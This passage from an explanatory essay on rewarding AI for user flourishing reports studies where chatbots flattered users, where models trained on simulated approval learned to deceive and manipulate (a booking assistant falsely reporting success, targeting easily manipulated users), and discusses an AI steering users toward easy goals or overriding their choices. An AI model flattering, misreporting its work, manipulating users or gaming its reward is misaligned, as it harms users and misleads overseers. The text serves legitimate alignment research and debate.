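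The result resembles the health coach example in the table. The ratings that a company would normally collect went up, while users' satisfaction with other people, which most accounts of flourishing include, went down. Rewarding what users choose would not correct this. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to.

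The fall in satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. They found no significant effect on intellectual humility, which counts against a quick decline in people's willingness to reconsider their views. Three weeks is too short to show whether users lose skills or friends. Ruan and colleagues add that the main results compare one chatbot with another, so they don't show how either compares with using no chatbot.

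The researchers also used written instructions to make the chatbots flatter people, so their experiment shows how sycophancy affects people, but not whether rewarding chatbots for satisfying users makes them sycophantic.

### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update also included other changes, so the episode suggests, but does not establish, that the ratings signal caused the flattery.

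Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to deceive and manipulate those users. A booking assistant, for example, learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, models learned to recognise those users and behave badly only with them. Extra safety training helped in some cases but in others left subtler forms of manipulation.

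This is the closest evidence for human wireheading, since the models raised their reward by influencing the people who supplied it. However, the users were language models, and real people might notice more or complain sooner. The 2 per cent result also shows why a developer can't rely on average satisfaction. If 98 users in 100 get honest help, the average doesn't show how the other two were treated, just as it doesn't show the coach's effect on one user's friendships.

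All these studies concern approval or the quality of advice. None trained an AI on a broad measure of flourishing and then gave it a chance to falsify the measurements, so they can't show whether such a reward resists wireheading better than a happiness rating.

### Who decides what flourishing is?

Flourishing scores reward an AI for doing what somebody thinks is good for users, rather than what users like, as ratings do, so they can be criticised as paternalistic. An AI that withholds a quick answer because struggle will improve the user replaces her judgement with its designers'. A company with a billion users could spread its own idea of a good life without telling anyone.

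Laukkonen and colleagues take the charge seriously and reply that users should choose the goals. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients benefit from expert judgement but make the final decision. One user might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might want help becoming more patient or learning to write without the assistant. The AI would then be holding the second user to a goal she chose herself. They also imagine a market in which charities and communities offer ready-made sets of values for people who don't want to write their own.

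This is a good answer to a company that imposes its values in secret, but a less complete one to the conflict between present and long-term wishes. Suppose a user asks her assistant in January to make her practise French every day, and in March tells it to stop and just translate. The assistant could treat the second request as a moment of weakness or as a change of mind. If it always obeys the latest request, the long-term goal has no effect. If it sometimes refuses, someone has to decide when, which again invites the charge of paternalism.

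Letting users choose their goals also gives the AI a chance to influence that choice. If its reward depends on whether users reach their goals, it can get more reward by steering them towards easy ones. A user who planned to speak French fluently might settle for learning to order coffee if the AI kept gently discouraging them. Users would then reach the goals they had endorsed, but the AI would have caused the stagnation that the target was meant to prevent.

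Some people can't choose for themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a parent could buy a set of values for a homeschooled child, but the parent's choice may narrow the child's life as much as a company's would. Most adults will probably keep the default settings, so whoever sets them will still have a lot of power.

### Protecting the conditions instead

An AI could protect what people need to shape their own lives without having to define the good life. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, defines flourishing as a set of conditions rather than a state to maximise. The conditions are that people exercise free will, form their own commitments, develop and use their own abilities, and live varied lives. This definition is part of a larger and stranger proposal that developers should teach AIs to treat the world as a simulation run for the sake of humanity's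 development, but it can be judged separately. Habdank reports no experiments on either the definition or the larger proposal.

These conditions go further than empowerment because they include using and developing abilities as well as having options. They also differ from maximising the number of free choices. An AI that did that might coerce one person to stop her from coercing five others, because the total would rise by four. Habdank's AI would not coerce anyone on another person's behalf, though it could protect the five in other ways. It would respect a competent adult's informed refusal of even life-saving help, but it would help an unconscious person, because she can refuse later only if she lives.

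A limit on the AI's conduct removes the incentive to push any measure of people's lives to an extreme, since the AI earns no reward for doing more than the limit requires. But a limit alone is a safety-only objective, so designers would have to combine it with a reward for useful work, such as the ordinary reward for a helpful answer. That reward could still give the AI an incentive to tamper, and someone would have to notice when the AI crossed a limit.

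The conditions can also conflict. Habdank rules out immersive virtual worlds and endless entertainment because they replace people's own choices, but also says that an AI should respect the choices people express. If a well-informed adult asked for Nozick's machine, an AI would have to override her present choice to protect her ability to go on choosing.
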